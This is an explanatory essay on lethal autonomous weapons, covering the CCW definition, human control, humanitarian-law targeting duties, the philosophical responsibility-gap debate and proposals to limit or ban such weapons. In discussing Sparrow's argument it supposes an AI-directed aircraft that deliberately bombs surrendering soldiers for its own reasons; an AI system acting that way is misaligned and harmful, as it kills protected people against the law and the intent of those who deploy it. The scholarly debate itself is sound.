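# Lethal autonomous weapons: limiting what the machine may decide, or keeping a human accountable

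## What autonomous weapons are, and what it means to be responsible for them

Lethal autonomous weapons are weapons that can pick out a target and attack it without a person carrying out those steps. Armed forces already use some, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and governments have argued for more than a decade about how to regulate them. Much of the argument is about who is responsible when such a weapon kills someone it should not have.

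One strategy for governing autonomous weapons is to set limits before use on what the weapon may decide or attack. These limits might forbid strikes on people, or allow strikes only on warships, inside a marked stretch of sea, for six hours. The other strategy allows the weapon more scope and tries to guarantee that an identifiable human or state answers for the result. A government can do both, and the draft rules that states are discussing contain some of each. The disagreement is over which strategy to rely on more. One question is whether it still matters that a machine chose the target if a commander will stand trial for a bad strike. Another is how much it matters whether a court could convict anyone if the machine can attack only missiles over open water.

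### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The working definition of a lethal autonomous weapons system comes from talks under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Member states hold these talks in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (December 2025) defines such a system as one or more weapons combined with other technology that together "can identify, select, and engage a target", meaning apply force to it, without a human operator carrying out those steps. A system still meets this definition if a human set the parameters of its targets beforehand, or if its users intend only to destroy equipment and kill nobody.

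A revised version went into the report that the group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Before the adoption, the group's chair put on record how the members understood the wording. He explained that the test is what a system can do. The purpose it was designed for and its primary function are irrelevant, and the group had considered wording based on them but did not adopt it. So a naval gun that its crew nearly always fires by hand is an autonomous weapon if it also has a mode in which it finds and shoots at targets by itself.

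The chair also excluded from the definition weapons that only strike targets chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as one particular enemy formation. The definition does cover a weapon if those people have named only a class of target, such as enemy tanks, and the weapon works out which of the objects in front of it to attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A human activates the weapon, and from then on its sensor readings, which may be of heat, shape, speed, sound or a radar signal, trigger the use of force. The weapon compares those readings with a target profile, the set of sensor characteristics that it treats as marking a target. This does not require artificial intelligence.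 On the ICRC's account, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon whose target profile is little more than weight or contact. Some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area until they find a target to dive on) also qualify, as do the close-in guns that protect ships from missiles and the active protection systems on armoured vehicles.

A remotely flown drone differs from an autonomous weapon because, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains, it may leave every decision about targets and force to its operator. A drone does not qualify merely because it steers itself to the area, nor does a missile merely because it locks on to a target that someone chose for it. Software that sifts intelligence and recommends targets is also excluded, since a person then decides whether to act on the recommendation. The definition does not settle how much of a decision that person really makes.

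### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on the subject often sort weapons by the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person has initiated or approved the strike. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part once the weapon is running.

The labels are handy but are poor guides to control. They describe a person's position just before a strike, but not what she can see, how long she has, or whether she could stop anything. The ICRC considers a weapon that selects and attacks targets too quickly for any user to intervene and prevent civilian harm. A person watching its screen is on the loop in name only. A weapon that nobody is watching may still be quite tightly controlled if its users have restricted it to twenty minutes in an empty area of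 ocean, searching for one type of warship.

The labels also hide the decisions that people make before a weapon is activated. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, makes this point in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The CCW experts spent two years on whether "identify" belonged in the definition next to "select" and "engage", dropping the word in May 2025 and restoring it in December. Sari thinks they were arguing about the wrong thing, because neither identifying nor selecting is ever wholly the machine's work. People choose the criteria for a class of targets, build the profile and decide how close a match must be. He thinks it is more useful to ask which parts of the job people finish before activation and which they hand over to the machine. That is persuasive, and answering the question requires going through an attack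 in order.

### An attack from planning to strike

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, sets the standard that every attack has to meet. Three of its duties matter most here, and the ICRC treats them as customary law as well as treaty law under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions:

- Distinction (Article 48): the parties must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
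- Proportionality (Article 51): nobody may launch an attack that they can expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions (Article 57): attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

In an ordinary planned attack, people apply these duties to a particular target. Sari's Lieber Institute article describes NATO's sequence. Political guidance determines which target sets anyone may consider. Analysts find and identify possible targets, compile what they know about them and test the intelligence. Someone then validates each target by determining that it is a lawful military objective, and commanders rank it against the others. Just before the strike, the crew must positively identify what is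 in front of them as the target on the list. When a target appears at short notice, people apply the same criteria much faster.

With an autonomous weapon, people do some of the work of targeting earlier and leave some of it to the machine. The Harpy, for example, is an Israeli loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. Its users can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, listens for emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile signatures and dives when it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack.

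People make decisions at several points in the life of such a weapon. During design, engineers choose the sensors, fill the library and set the confidence that a match requires. These technical choices determine what the weapon can mistake for a target. The state then decides whether to approve the weapon. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges it to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, and the ICRC adds that a change in how the weapon selects or attacks targets, for example through machine learning, calls for a new review. A reviewer who cannot predict what the weapon will do has no sound basis for approving it.

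Next, someone chooses the settings for the mission. The GGE on LAWS listed the main ones in its December draft: the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks the weapon may make by itself. Someone then orders the launch and activates the weapon. After that, what people can still do depends on how others built the weapon. An operator may supervise and abort if there is a working link. Otherwise, the remaining safeguard is a mechanism installed earlier, such as a timer that makes the weapon shut down or destroy itself. The ICRC wants such a mechanism, with a backup, on any autonomous weapon that its user cannot monitor and switch off in time.

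Lawyers disagree about which of these moments counts legally. The ICRC holds that each attack begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a human can make the judgement the law requires. On this view, the commander must be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. Sari replies in his Lieber Institute article that this cannot be done. He breaks the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one classified. If the weapon picks its own target, only the weapon can do the last task. A commander can establish in advance that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but not that the object that triggers the sensor will be a rocket launcher rather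 than a civilian vehicle.

Sari is surely right that when a commander activates the weapon, there is no particular object to verify. He also finds the ICRC inconsistent, since it rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance while asking commanders to do something very like it. The ICRC's partial exception for things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, weakens this charge. Verifying those objects, which the commander cannot do at activation, is less likely to change whether they count as military objectives. Verification matters a great deal for anything whose status can change between launch and strike. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon hits it. A target profile that matched the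 bus while it carried soldiers would still match it then.

### Four things called responsibility

Suppose a radar-hunting munition strikes a civilian port's radar because the radar's signal happens to resemble an entry in the munition's library, and the strike kills two technicians. "Who is responsible?" could then mean at least four different things.

Asking who is responsible may be asking who or what caused the deaths. The munition did, and so did the engineer who compiled the library and the officer who ordered the launch. But being a cause tells us little by itself about who should be held accountable, since storms cause deaths too.

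Asking who is responsible may mean asking who is blameworthy, that is, who deserves blame for what happened. The engineer might deserve some blame if she copied the signature carelessly, but perhaps nobody does if the resemblance was a coincidence that no test would have caught.

Or the families may want someone to explain what was done. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must give that explanation and bear consequences for what was done. An officer can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong, simply because the munition was under her command, and she might lose that command as a consequence.

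Finally, liability is a legal duty to pay or to accept punishment. It does not always require blameworthiness. A state may have to compensate the families for the acts of its forces even if every individual involved behaved well. Criminal punishment, however, normally requires some fault in the person punished.

These do not always occur together. A state can pay full compensation without anyone explaining what happened, and a commander can deserve blame that no court ever assigns. Governments often fail to distinguish them. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, states and individuals remain "responsible and accountable" for their decisions about these weapons, and responsibility cannot pass to a machine, but the draft does not define either word. It is clear enough about where liability may not go, but it does not help anyone identify who deserves blame for what happened to the two technicians.

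Responsibility can also mean a duty before a weapon is used or judgement afterwards. An officer is responsible for a munition's settings before launch, and she may be held responsible for the result. Most of the duties in the December draft apply before use: legal review, realistic testing, training, and limits on area and duration. The duty to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law applies afterwards. The limiting strategy works mainly through duties held beforehand, and the accountability strategy relies heavily on judgement after the event, but the two strategies overlap. The draft's accountability measures include understandable controls and training for the people who use them, which states would need to have in place before any launch. Without them, an inquiry might find that the officer formally in charge had no idea what her weapon would do.

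### Control and knowledge

That officer would be hard to blame. Aristotle excused people for what they did under compulsion or in ignorance, and most philosophers still think blame requires two conditions. The control condition requires that the act was up to the person, meaning that she could have done otherwise and that what she did made a difference to the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what the act would do.

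Ignorance does not excuse someone who skipped the briefing, because he should have known what it covered. Similarly, a driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control when he crashes, but he had it when he set off exhausted. Knowledge and control both come in degrees, so a person may deserve some blame without deserving all of it.

Someone who launches an autonomous weapon meets the conditions for responsibility in part. She controls whether it flies, where, and for how long. If she was trained well, she also knows its target profile and roughly how often it errs. But as the ICRC points out, users of these weapons do not choose the specific person or object that triggers the strike, and probably will not know which it will be, or exactly when and where. Soldiers have fired with incomplete knowledge for as long as there has been artillery, and a person who knowingly takes a bad risk can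 deserve blame for the result without having foreseen the particular victim. Responsibility is harder to assign when the risk looked acceptable, everyone did their job, and the weapon still killed the wrong people. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in such cases, meaning that someone ought to be responsible for the harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible.

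## The argument that nobody can fairly be blamed

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), *The responsibility gap*, a paper about learning machines in general. It begins by noting that people usually hold whoever had control of a machine responsible for what happens. The manufacturer makes clear how the machine will behave, in a manual or by common understanding, and an operator who knows this can decide what to do with it. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

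Sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine to be fairly blamed for what it does. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a Mars rover during a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The rover falls into a hole. We would not blame the technician or anyone else, and society bears the loss.

Suppose that the rover steers itself and learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses this data to choose its route. Then it drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to go there. The programmer can say that he chose a sensible method and implemented it correctly, and that the rover acted on data it collected after landing. Matthias makes the same point about a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour.

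Matthias gives a technical explanation of how programmers lose control. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every line and can find and fix any error. An expert system draws its own conclusions from stored rules, but people can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it learns as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only check it by running test cases. With reinforcement learning, the system keeps learning by trial and error while in use, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias says the programmer becomes a "creator of software organisms". Human supervision often can't make up for this loss of control, because people use such machines where no expert is available or where events move too fast for one.

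Matthias thought it unrealistic to stop using learning machines, and asked instead for changes in moral practice and in law. He also conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without advertising the dangers. This concession matters more than he allowed, because a person who cannot control what a machine does next may still have controlled whether to release it and what to tell the buyers.

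His argument also fits some autonomous weapons much better than others. If the Harpy's library of radar signals contains an error, investigators can look for whoever put it there. Miller (2025) points out that even a weapon that learns may be fairly predictable if its users prevent it from updating itself during a mission. Its makers might still be unable to read its weights, but they would at least send out the same system they tested.

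### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war in *Killer Robots*. He asks the reader to imagine an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine understands the situation and acts for reasons, not because of a targeting error or confusion about orders. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or bombed them to frighten the soldiers who were watching. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

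His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if there is someone whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, the candidates are its programmers, the commander who ordered its use, and the weapon itself.
3. It would be unfair to hold the programmers responsible.
4. It would be unfair to hold the commander responsible.
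5. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
6. So it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow uses "responsibility" to mean moral and legal responsibility, including being a proper target for punishment. Himmelreich (2019) thinks the opening premise echoes the just war theorist Michael Walzer, who held that there is no justice in war without men and women who are ultimately responsible. Sparrow defends the premise by arguing that killing people without anyone answering for the decision treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it. He adds that the rules of war presuppose people whom they bind, and that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody can identify the criminals. He allows for accidents, so a weapon fails his test only if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the casualties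 it causes.

He thinks programmers can't fairly be blamed, for two reasons. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case whoever deploys it takes on the risk. And a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Holding them responsible for those choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

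The commander is a harder case. An officer who orders a long-range artillery barrage is responsible for the shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow says the same would be true of autonomous weapons if autonomy meant only that they were somewhat unpredictable. But these weapons are supposed to be better than artillery because they choose their own targets. The commander's orders influence what such a weapon does but don't determine it. The more the machine makes the choice itself, the less fair it is to punish the commander for it.

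The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. To hold something responsible is to regard it as fit for praise, blame, reward and punishment, and Sparrow thinks punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could switch a robot off, restrict its movements or destroy it, but none of this would be punishment unless its suffering mattered morally, so that we would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will meet that standard. A machine that did would be a moral person, and sending it to die in our place would defeat the purpose of building it.

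Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier makes real decisions that the adults who sent him do not fully control, yet he understands too little of what he is doing to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks the weapons will likewise be too autonomous to be somebody's tool but will have too little moral understanding to be guilty. Blaming nobody would be an injustice to the victims, but if an army blames the commanding officer, it risks punishing her unjustly for something she could not control.

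He also considered the remedy of requiring a human to approve every strike. He accepted that this would work in the short to medium term, but expected faster combat and vulnerable radio links to lead armies to abandon it.

Sparrow's argument applies only to machines that choose in some fuller sense than the CCW definition requires. He says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. A munition that bombs surrendering soldiers because its sensors cannot recognise a white flag is autonomous under the CCW definition, but it has not decided anything in Sparrow's sense. The people who sent it against soldiers, knowing that it could not recognise surrender, would be easy to blame.

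### Candidates missing from the list

Sparrow's three candidates leave out most of the organisations involved in a military killing. Companies sell weapons, ministries buy them, reviewers approve them, and a chain of officers sets the terms of their use. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military hierarchy already provides a way to distribute responsibility for what these weapons do. Miller considers this responsibility collective, in the sense of joint, so that politicians, commanders, designers, manufacturers and operators who knew what the weapon might do each have a share.

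How much responsibility a designer bears depends on what she is supposed to have done wrong. Galliott and Forge (2021), in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, agree that designers bear more responsibility than Sparrow suggests. Jai Galliott thinks that the designer keeps some responsibility when her weapon kills innocent people, because she built it to kill and knew that the programming might be imperfect. He would also hold manufacturers and the governments that oversee them responsible for preventing harm. John Forge, however, holds the designer responsible for providing a means of killing, but for particular deaths only if she had reason to believe that her weapon would be used in the conflict where they occurred. Otherwise, he says, Paul Mauser would be responsible for massacres that the Germans carried out in the Second World War with a rifle he designed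 in 1898.

So the premise that there are only three candidates for blame is false. Sparrow's best reply is that a longer list does not help if nobody on it did anything wrong. A fault can be traced to whoever committed it, for example a reviewer who approved a weapon he had not understood. But if the designers tested properly, the reviewers were thorough and the officers kept to the rules, nobody is to blame. The state might still owe compensation, and the law has other remedies, but it is doubtful whether a state can be punished in Sparrow's sense, because although its taxpayers might suffer, the state itself does not.

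### A commander who knows the risk

Many critics reply that the commander is responsible simply because she chose to use the weapon. Himmelreich argues that Sparrow's reasoning depends on the mistaken assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm. He offers a sufficient condition for control, which is roughly that the outcome occurs when the commander gives the order and does not occur when she withholds it, across relevantly similar situations. The outcome doesn't have to match what she ordered, just as a gunman who hopes to kill one person and kills another is no less responsible for the death.

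Himmelreich restricts this to cases where the commander had a real choice and holding back would not have carried the same risk of harm. He also considers only her control, setting aside what she knew. Miller addresses knowledge, and holds commanders and politicians morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon causes if they deployed it when they knew, or should have known, that it was unpredictable.

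This is a strong answer to Sparrow where the risk was plainly too high. An officer who releases a poorly tested weapon over a town deserves blame for the deaths, just as she would for shelling the town blindly. Sparrow all but concedes this in his comparison with artillery. To reject the answer, he has to say that the machine's own choice comes between her decision and the deaths in a way that a gust of wind blowing a shell off course does not.

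Rare errors are more difficult. Suppose a weapon had a very low error rate in trials, the target was important, and the officer launched it over an area with few civilians. It kills a family. Her order reliably exposed people to a small risk, but it did not reliably lead to that family's death, since most launches like hers would have harmed no civilians. Even if we grant that she controlled the outcome and knew it was possible, she may have done nothing wrong, because the duties of precaution and proportionality allow some risk to civilians. So there may well be nobody to blame, mainly because the risk was acceptable rather than because the machine was autonomous.

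### Whose choice it was

Robillard, in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that a weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or is not, with no middle ground. If it is not, the people who built and used it are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what they were contributing to and could have done otherwise. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was a genuine accident, no more puzzling than a gun jamming. If the weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, but it may also have rights, and we could be wronging it by reprogramming it or sending it to war.

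Robillard himself thinks these weapons are not agents. He would judge one as we judge an institution, as a set of decision procedures that people designed. He sees no moral difference between running those procedures in software and running them in an office full of clerks. He also thinks talk of a responsibility gap does harm, because it encourages designers and officers to see the machine's conduct as having nothing to do with them.

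Sparrow's example of child soldiers is the natural reply to Robillard, since children seem to be the partial agents that he says cannot exist. Agency could come in degrees, and so could the moral understanding that makes someone fit for blame. But Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the example against Sparrow, citing Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa. Kony and the adults who helped him were clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Similarly, someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets him drive off alone is responsible if he crashes, even though the learner can nearly drive.

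That seems right about Kony, and it shows that partial autonomy does not excuse whoever deployed the weapon. But Kony was doing something terrible before any child fired a shot, and giving a learner the keys is negligent even if he gets home safely. Simpson and Müller accept that there can be a responsibility gap when the adults did nothing terrible or negligent. Their example is the two ten-year-olds who killed the toddler James Bulger in Britain in 1993. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen the killing, nobody was fully responsible for it. Whether a commander is more like Kony or those parents depends on how the weapon performed in testing and where she sent it.

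A reader who commented on Robillard's post argued that even if Robillard is right in principle, assigning blame may be impossible in practice. When one group builds the learning system, another determines when it fires and a third decides where to send it, each group's contribution to a particular death may be too small for any inquiry to measure. This gap in responsibility is more modest than Sparrow's, but it is the one that investigators and courts would encounter.

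### An acceptable rate of error

Armies might nevertheless accept some blameless deaths, as societies do with bridges and drugs. Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons on this basis. Every engineered product has what they call a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it ought to have given its value, its cost, and who is exposed to its failures. A bridge might have to carry five-ton vehicles and survive moderate earthquakes. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame, and probably the inspector is too. If it collapses because somebody drove a seven-ton truck across it, the driver is to blame. If a flood that comes once in 300 years sweeps away a properly built bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame, because nobody had a duty to build a bridge that could withstand such a flood.

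Simpson and Müller suppose that a safety standard allows an antimalarial drug to cause hallucinations in at most one patient in a thousand. When one patient hallucinates, nobody can tell from his case alone whether the drug meets the standard. The company might owe him compensation, and Simpson and Müller call it responsible in that sense, but it is not blameworthy if the drug was worth selling despite the risk.

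Applied to weapons, this means that public authorities set the required reliability and test for it, engineers build to it, and commanders use the weapon only within its specified conditions. Anyone who fails in their part is to blame for the deaths that result. If they all do their part, some civilians may still die without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller give an imaginary rate of one non-combatant attacked for every hundred combatants. Matthias would object, since he didn't think statistics about a machine's overall performance settled who is responsible for a particular error. Simpson and Müller could agree and still say that in some cases nobody is responsible.

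They see the difficulty with comparing weapons to bridges. People who cross a bridge benefit from it and accept its risks, but enemy civilians never agreed to an autonomous weapon, and an army that sends machines instead of soldiers may be moving danger from its own troops onto them. To work out when that would be unfair, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 of them can be expected to die. Four policies would reduce the toll:

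| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but seems wrong, because it makes a million people worse off for the benefit of the rest. Policy G makes everybody safer, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could resemble G. One side's soldiers would escape the danger entirely, and civilians on the other side would face less of it than before. Policy H would be fairer than G, but it is not available, because the technology removes all the risk for one group and only some for the other.

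The resemblance depends on two conditions. A force that includes autonomous weapons must pose a lower risk of unjust death to enemy civilians than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as the technology allows. If the weapons turned out to raise the risk, using them would be wrong. Simpson and Müller do not claim to know in general whether the weapons raise or lower it. They report that the roboticist Ronald Arkin expects them to reduce the risk, while Noel Sharkey, another roboticist, expects them to increase it.

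These conditions demand more than accurate weapons. They concern the total risk from all the force's operations, so a weapon that errs half as often per strike does not make civilians safer if the army then strikes three times as often. They also require someone to know the error rate, and trials on a test range may be a poor guide to the rate in a city where the enemy has started to disguise its vehicles. Simpson and Müller add that meeting both conditions would not settle whether the weapons are permissible, because easy access to them might still make wars more likely.

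Sparrow could answer that the comparison leaves out what is distinctive about killing. Unlike a flood, an autonomous weapon is designed to pick out something to destroy, and he thinks the dead are owed someone who answers for that choice. Simpson and Müller reply that people will stop finding such weapons disrespectful once they are used to them, as happened with artillery. That is a prediction about attitudes, and people can get used to things that are wrong. Still, if the error rate really is acceptable and everyone has taken proper care, Sparrow is now objecting that nobody is guilty, rather than that a guilty person has escaped.

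### Deaths without blame

Responsibility gaps are less obviously bad in themselves than the literature often assumes. In 2022 the philosopher Peter Königs asked those who worry about these gaps to say when they occur and why they matter. He considered two reasons for concern, one based on the gaps' consequences and one on the rules of just conduct in war, and found neither convincing. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, similarly argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create gaps, and that any gaps they do create are not necessarily a problem.

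Königs has a point about consequences. People are glad when a disease kills fewer patients, even if nobody is to blame for the remaining deaths, and it would be strange to choose a weapon that kills more civilians because more soldiers can be blamed for the deaths. The best reply is that blame affects how many people die. Officers who expect to answer for errors have a reason to test weapons and hold back doubtful strikes, and they may lose that reason if they can always blame the machine. This reply works only if careless officers can expect to be blamed, and there is no reason to excuse them. If the only errors nobody can be blamed for are those made despite proper care, officers keep most of their incentive to be careful. But it may be hard to prove that an error was due to carelessness.

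Some of what people want after a killing is not blame at all. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps that artificial intelligence can open, and only one concerns blame. The radar-hunting munition that killed two technicians at a civilian port could involve all of them:

- A culpability gap, if there is nobody whom others can legitimately blame for the deaths.
- A moral accountability gap, if the people involved cannot explain to themselves or to one another why the strike happened, because the system obscured part of the reasoning.
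- A public accountability gap, if citizens cannot get an explanation from the officials who acted in their name.
- An active responsibility gap, if designers and users are not sufficiently aware of their duty to prevent such harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out.

They place Matthias's argument under the culpability gap and stress that machine learning is not the only cause of gaps. This is useful because the remedies differ. Good records and controls that operators understand would help with explanations, and training would help people recognise their duties. These measures would not make an innocent person guilty, but they could give the technicians' families an account of what happened and who made which decisions, which is much of what Sparrow says relatives are owed.

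John Danaher uses "retribution gap" to describe cases where a robot causes a wrongful harm and people strongly want to punish someone, but nobody deserves it. Neither compensation nor a clear explanation would remove that desire. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the related case against military robots the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and treats Sparrow's paper as its fullest statement. Danaher is probably right about the psychology, but wanting to punish someone does not mean that anyone deserves it. The practical danger is that an army will punish a junior officer who did nothing wrong to satisfy that desire, which is the injustice to soldiers that Sparrow feared.

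### From a gap to a ban

Sparrow's conclusion follows only if the responsibility gap is typical of the weapon and cannot be closed. Matthias started from much the same loss of control but asked society to change how it assigns responsibility. The objections to Sparrow leave a narrower problem than he described, consisting of errors that occur despite proper care and cases in which nobody can find out who was at fault. Both become more common as weapons grow more complex and armies use them in more varied places. Governments can address this by limiting what the machine may decide or by keeping a human accountable.

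Sparrow holds a commander responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, as artillery is, so his argument gives governments a reason to keep weapons from becoming so autonomous that no commander can fairly be blamed for what they do. Simpson and Müller call for regulation rather than a ban, but they find autonomous weapons easiest to defend where there are few civilians, as in air-to-air combat, the deep sea, space and almost uninhabited land. They also require the risk to be as low as the technology allows, which would justify many limits. A defender of limits can go further and argue that keeping control over a weapon matters more than having someone to blame for it.

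Governments can instead decide who answers for a weapon before anyone launches it. A senior person might accept responsibility in advance, which Champagne and Tonkens call a "blank check" in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. Someone who thinks this can work may share every worry that Matthias and Sparrow raised about control and still oppose a ban.

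## The case for limiting what the machine may decide

Supporters of limits mainly want to prevent wrongful killings, rather than ensure that somebody answers for them afterwards. The person who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know what it will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC (2021) calls this a loss of human control over the use of force, and argues that limits can restore some of that control. If a weapon can attack only warships, in a small area of empty sea, for one hour, the commander still doesn't know which ship it will hit, but she has a good idea of everything it could hit and can decide whether she would accept the worst outcome.

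The ICRC has urged states to agree on limits since 2015, and campaign groups want much the same. Four days before the CCW's review conference in November, Human Rights Watch (2026) published a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots. The three called for a new protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, and they wanted states to act before armies came to depend on the weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not agree to make it legally binding.

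### From measures of control to a treaty

A detailed account of these limits came from Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. They asked what the user of an autonomous weapon has to be able to do. Their answer was that she must be reasonably certain of its effects in the place where she uses it, and that the use of force must reflect her own judgement and intent. They then sorted the ways of achieving this into three groups:

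- Controls on the weapon, such as the types of target it may attack, the area and time in which it may do so, the munitions it carries, and a mechanism that shuts it down if something goes wrong.
- Controls on the surroundings, such as fences, warnings and exclusion zones that keep civilians away.
- Controls through interaction with the weapon, which allow people to supervise it and step in.

These measures can partly make up for one another. If the enemy is likely to jam the radio link, the user cannot count on being able to step in, so she needs a narrower set of targets or a shorter mission. The same is true on a ship under attack from many missiles at once, where nobody could consider each target in time. Boulanin and colleagues drew on a 2019 workshop where participants tried out different combinations in fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. They concluded that no single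 combination suits every case, although most cases would need measures from all three groups. They did not say whether states should adopt the measures as treaty law, technical standards or good practice.

The ICRC has since become more definite. In May 2021 it called for legally binding rules and proposed outright bans on unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people, two kinds that the 2020 study had treated as especially hard to control. Its later paper on humanitarian law derived each limit from the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. In August 2026 the ICRC drafted two provisions that it found missing from the CCW experts' text. One would ban weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, a restriction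 that negotiators had removed from earlier drafts.

### What the ICRC would ban

The ICRC proposes that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and put strict limits on all others.

The ICRC calls a weapon unpredictable if its user cannot understand, predict and explain how it works and what it will do. The user needs to know what the sensors measure, what the target profile contains, how the weapon might fail and how an enemy might fool it. Using a weapon without this knowledge is like firing blind, which the law already forbids. The ban would cover how a weapon is used as well as its design, so it could allow a weapon over open water but forbid it over a city. The ICRC thinks the ban is likely to cover weapons that use machine learning, as well as some swarms, because drones acting together can behave in ways nobody planned.

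It is hard to say how unpredictable a weapon must be for such a ban to cover it. Boulanin and colleagues accept that engineers cannot foresee a system's behaviour in every situation, and the ICRC asks only for a reasonable degree of certainty, without saying how much that is. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, told Defense One (2021) to expect arguments over what counts as "unpredictable" if states took up the proposal. The ICRC's examples don't settle the question. A weapon that cannot keep learning during a mission may, as Miller argued, be fairly predictable. It may perhaps be more predictable than one that follows simple rules in a place its designers never considered. A good test would measure how reliably people can forecast what the weapon does, whatever method its makers used.

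The ban on targeting people has a clearer boundary and, I would expect most readers to agree, a stronger legal argument behind it.

Whether soldiers may attack a person depends on what that person is doing and why. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for his own gain, he keeps his protection from attack, but if he is taking them to the enemy, he loses it for as long as he takes part in hostilities. A sensor would record the same thing in both cases. It might also record similar movements when one soldier puts down his rifle to surrender and another lifts his to fire. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, and others treat it as a request to talk.

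A person's status can also change within seconds, long after the commander has made her assessment. If an army released large numbers of these weapons, they could go on striking soldiers who were already wounded or surrendering. The ICRC warns that this could violate the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. In its August 2026 working paper, it also warns that police forces, armed groups or terrorists could acquire the weapons. Many supporters of the ban also think it is wrong in itself to leave a decision to kill to a machine, however few mistakes it makes.

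Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) faults the CCW talks for not dealing with weapons that target people. The campaign also fears that states will concentrate on compliance with existing law and neglect the wider importance of meaningful human control, which is enough human influence over a weapon for its effects to count as someone's doing.

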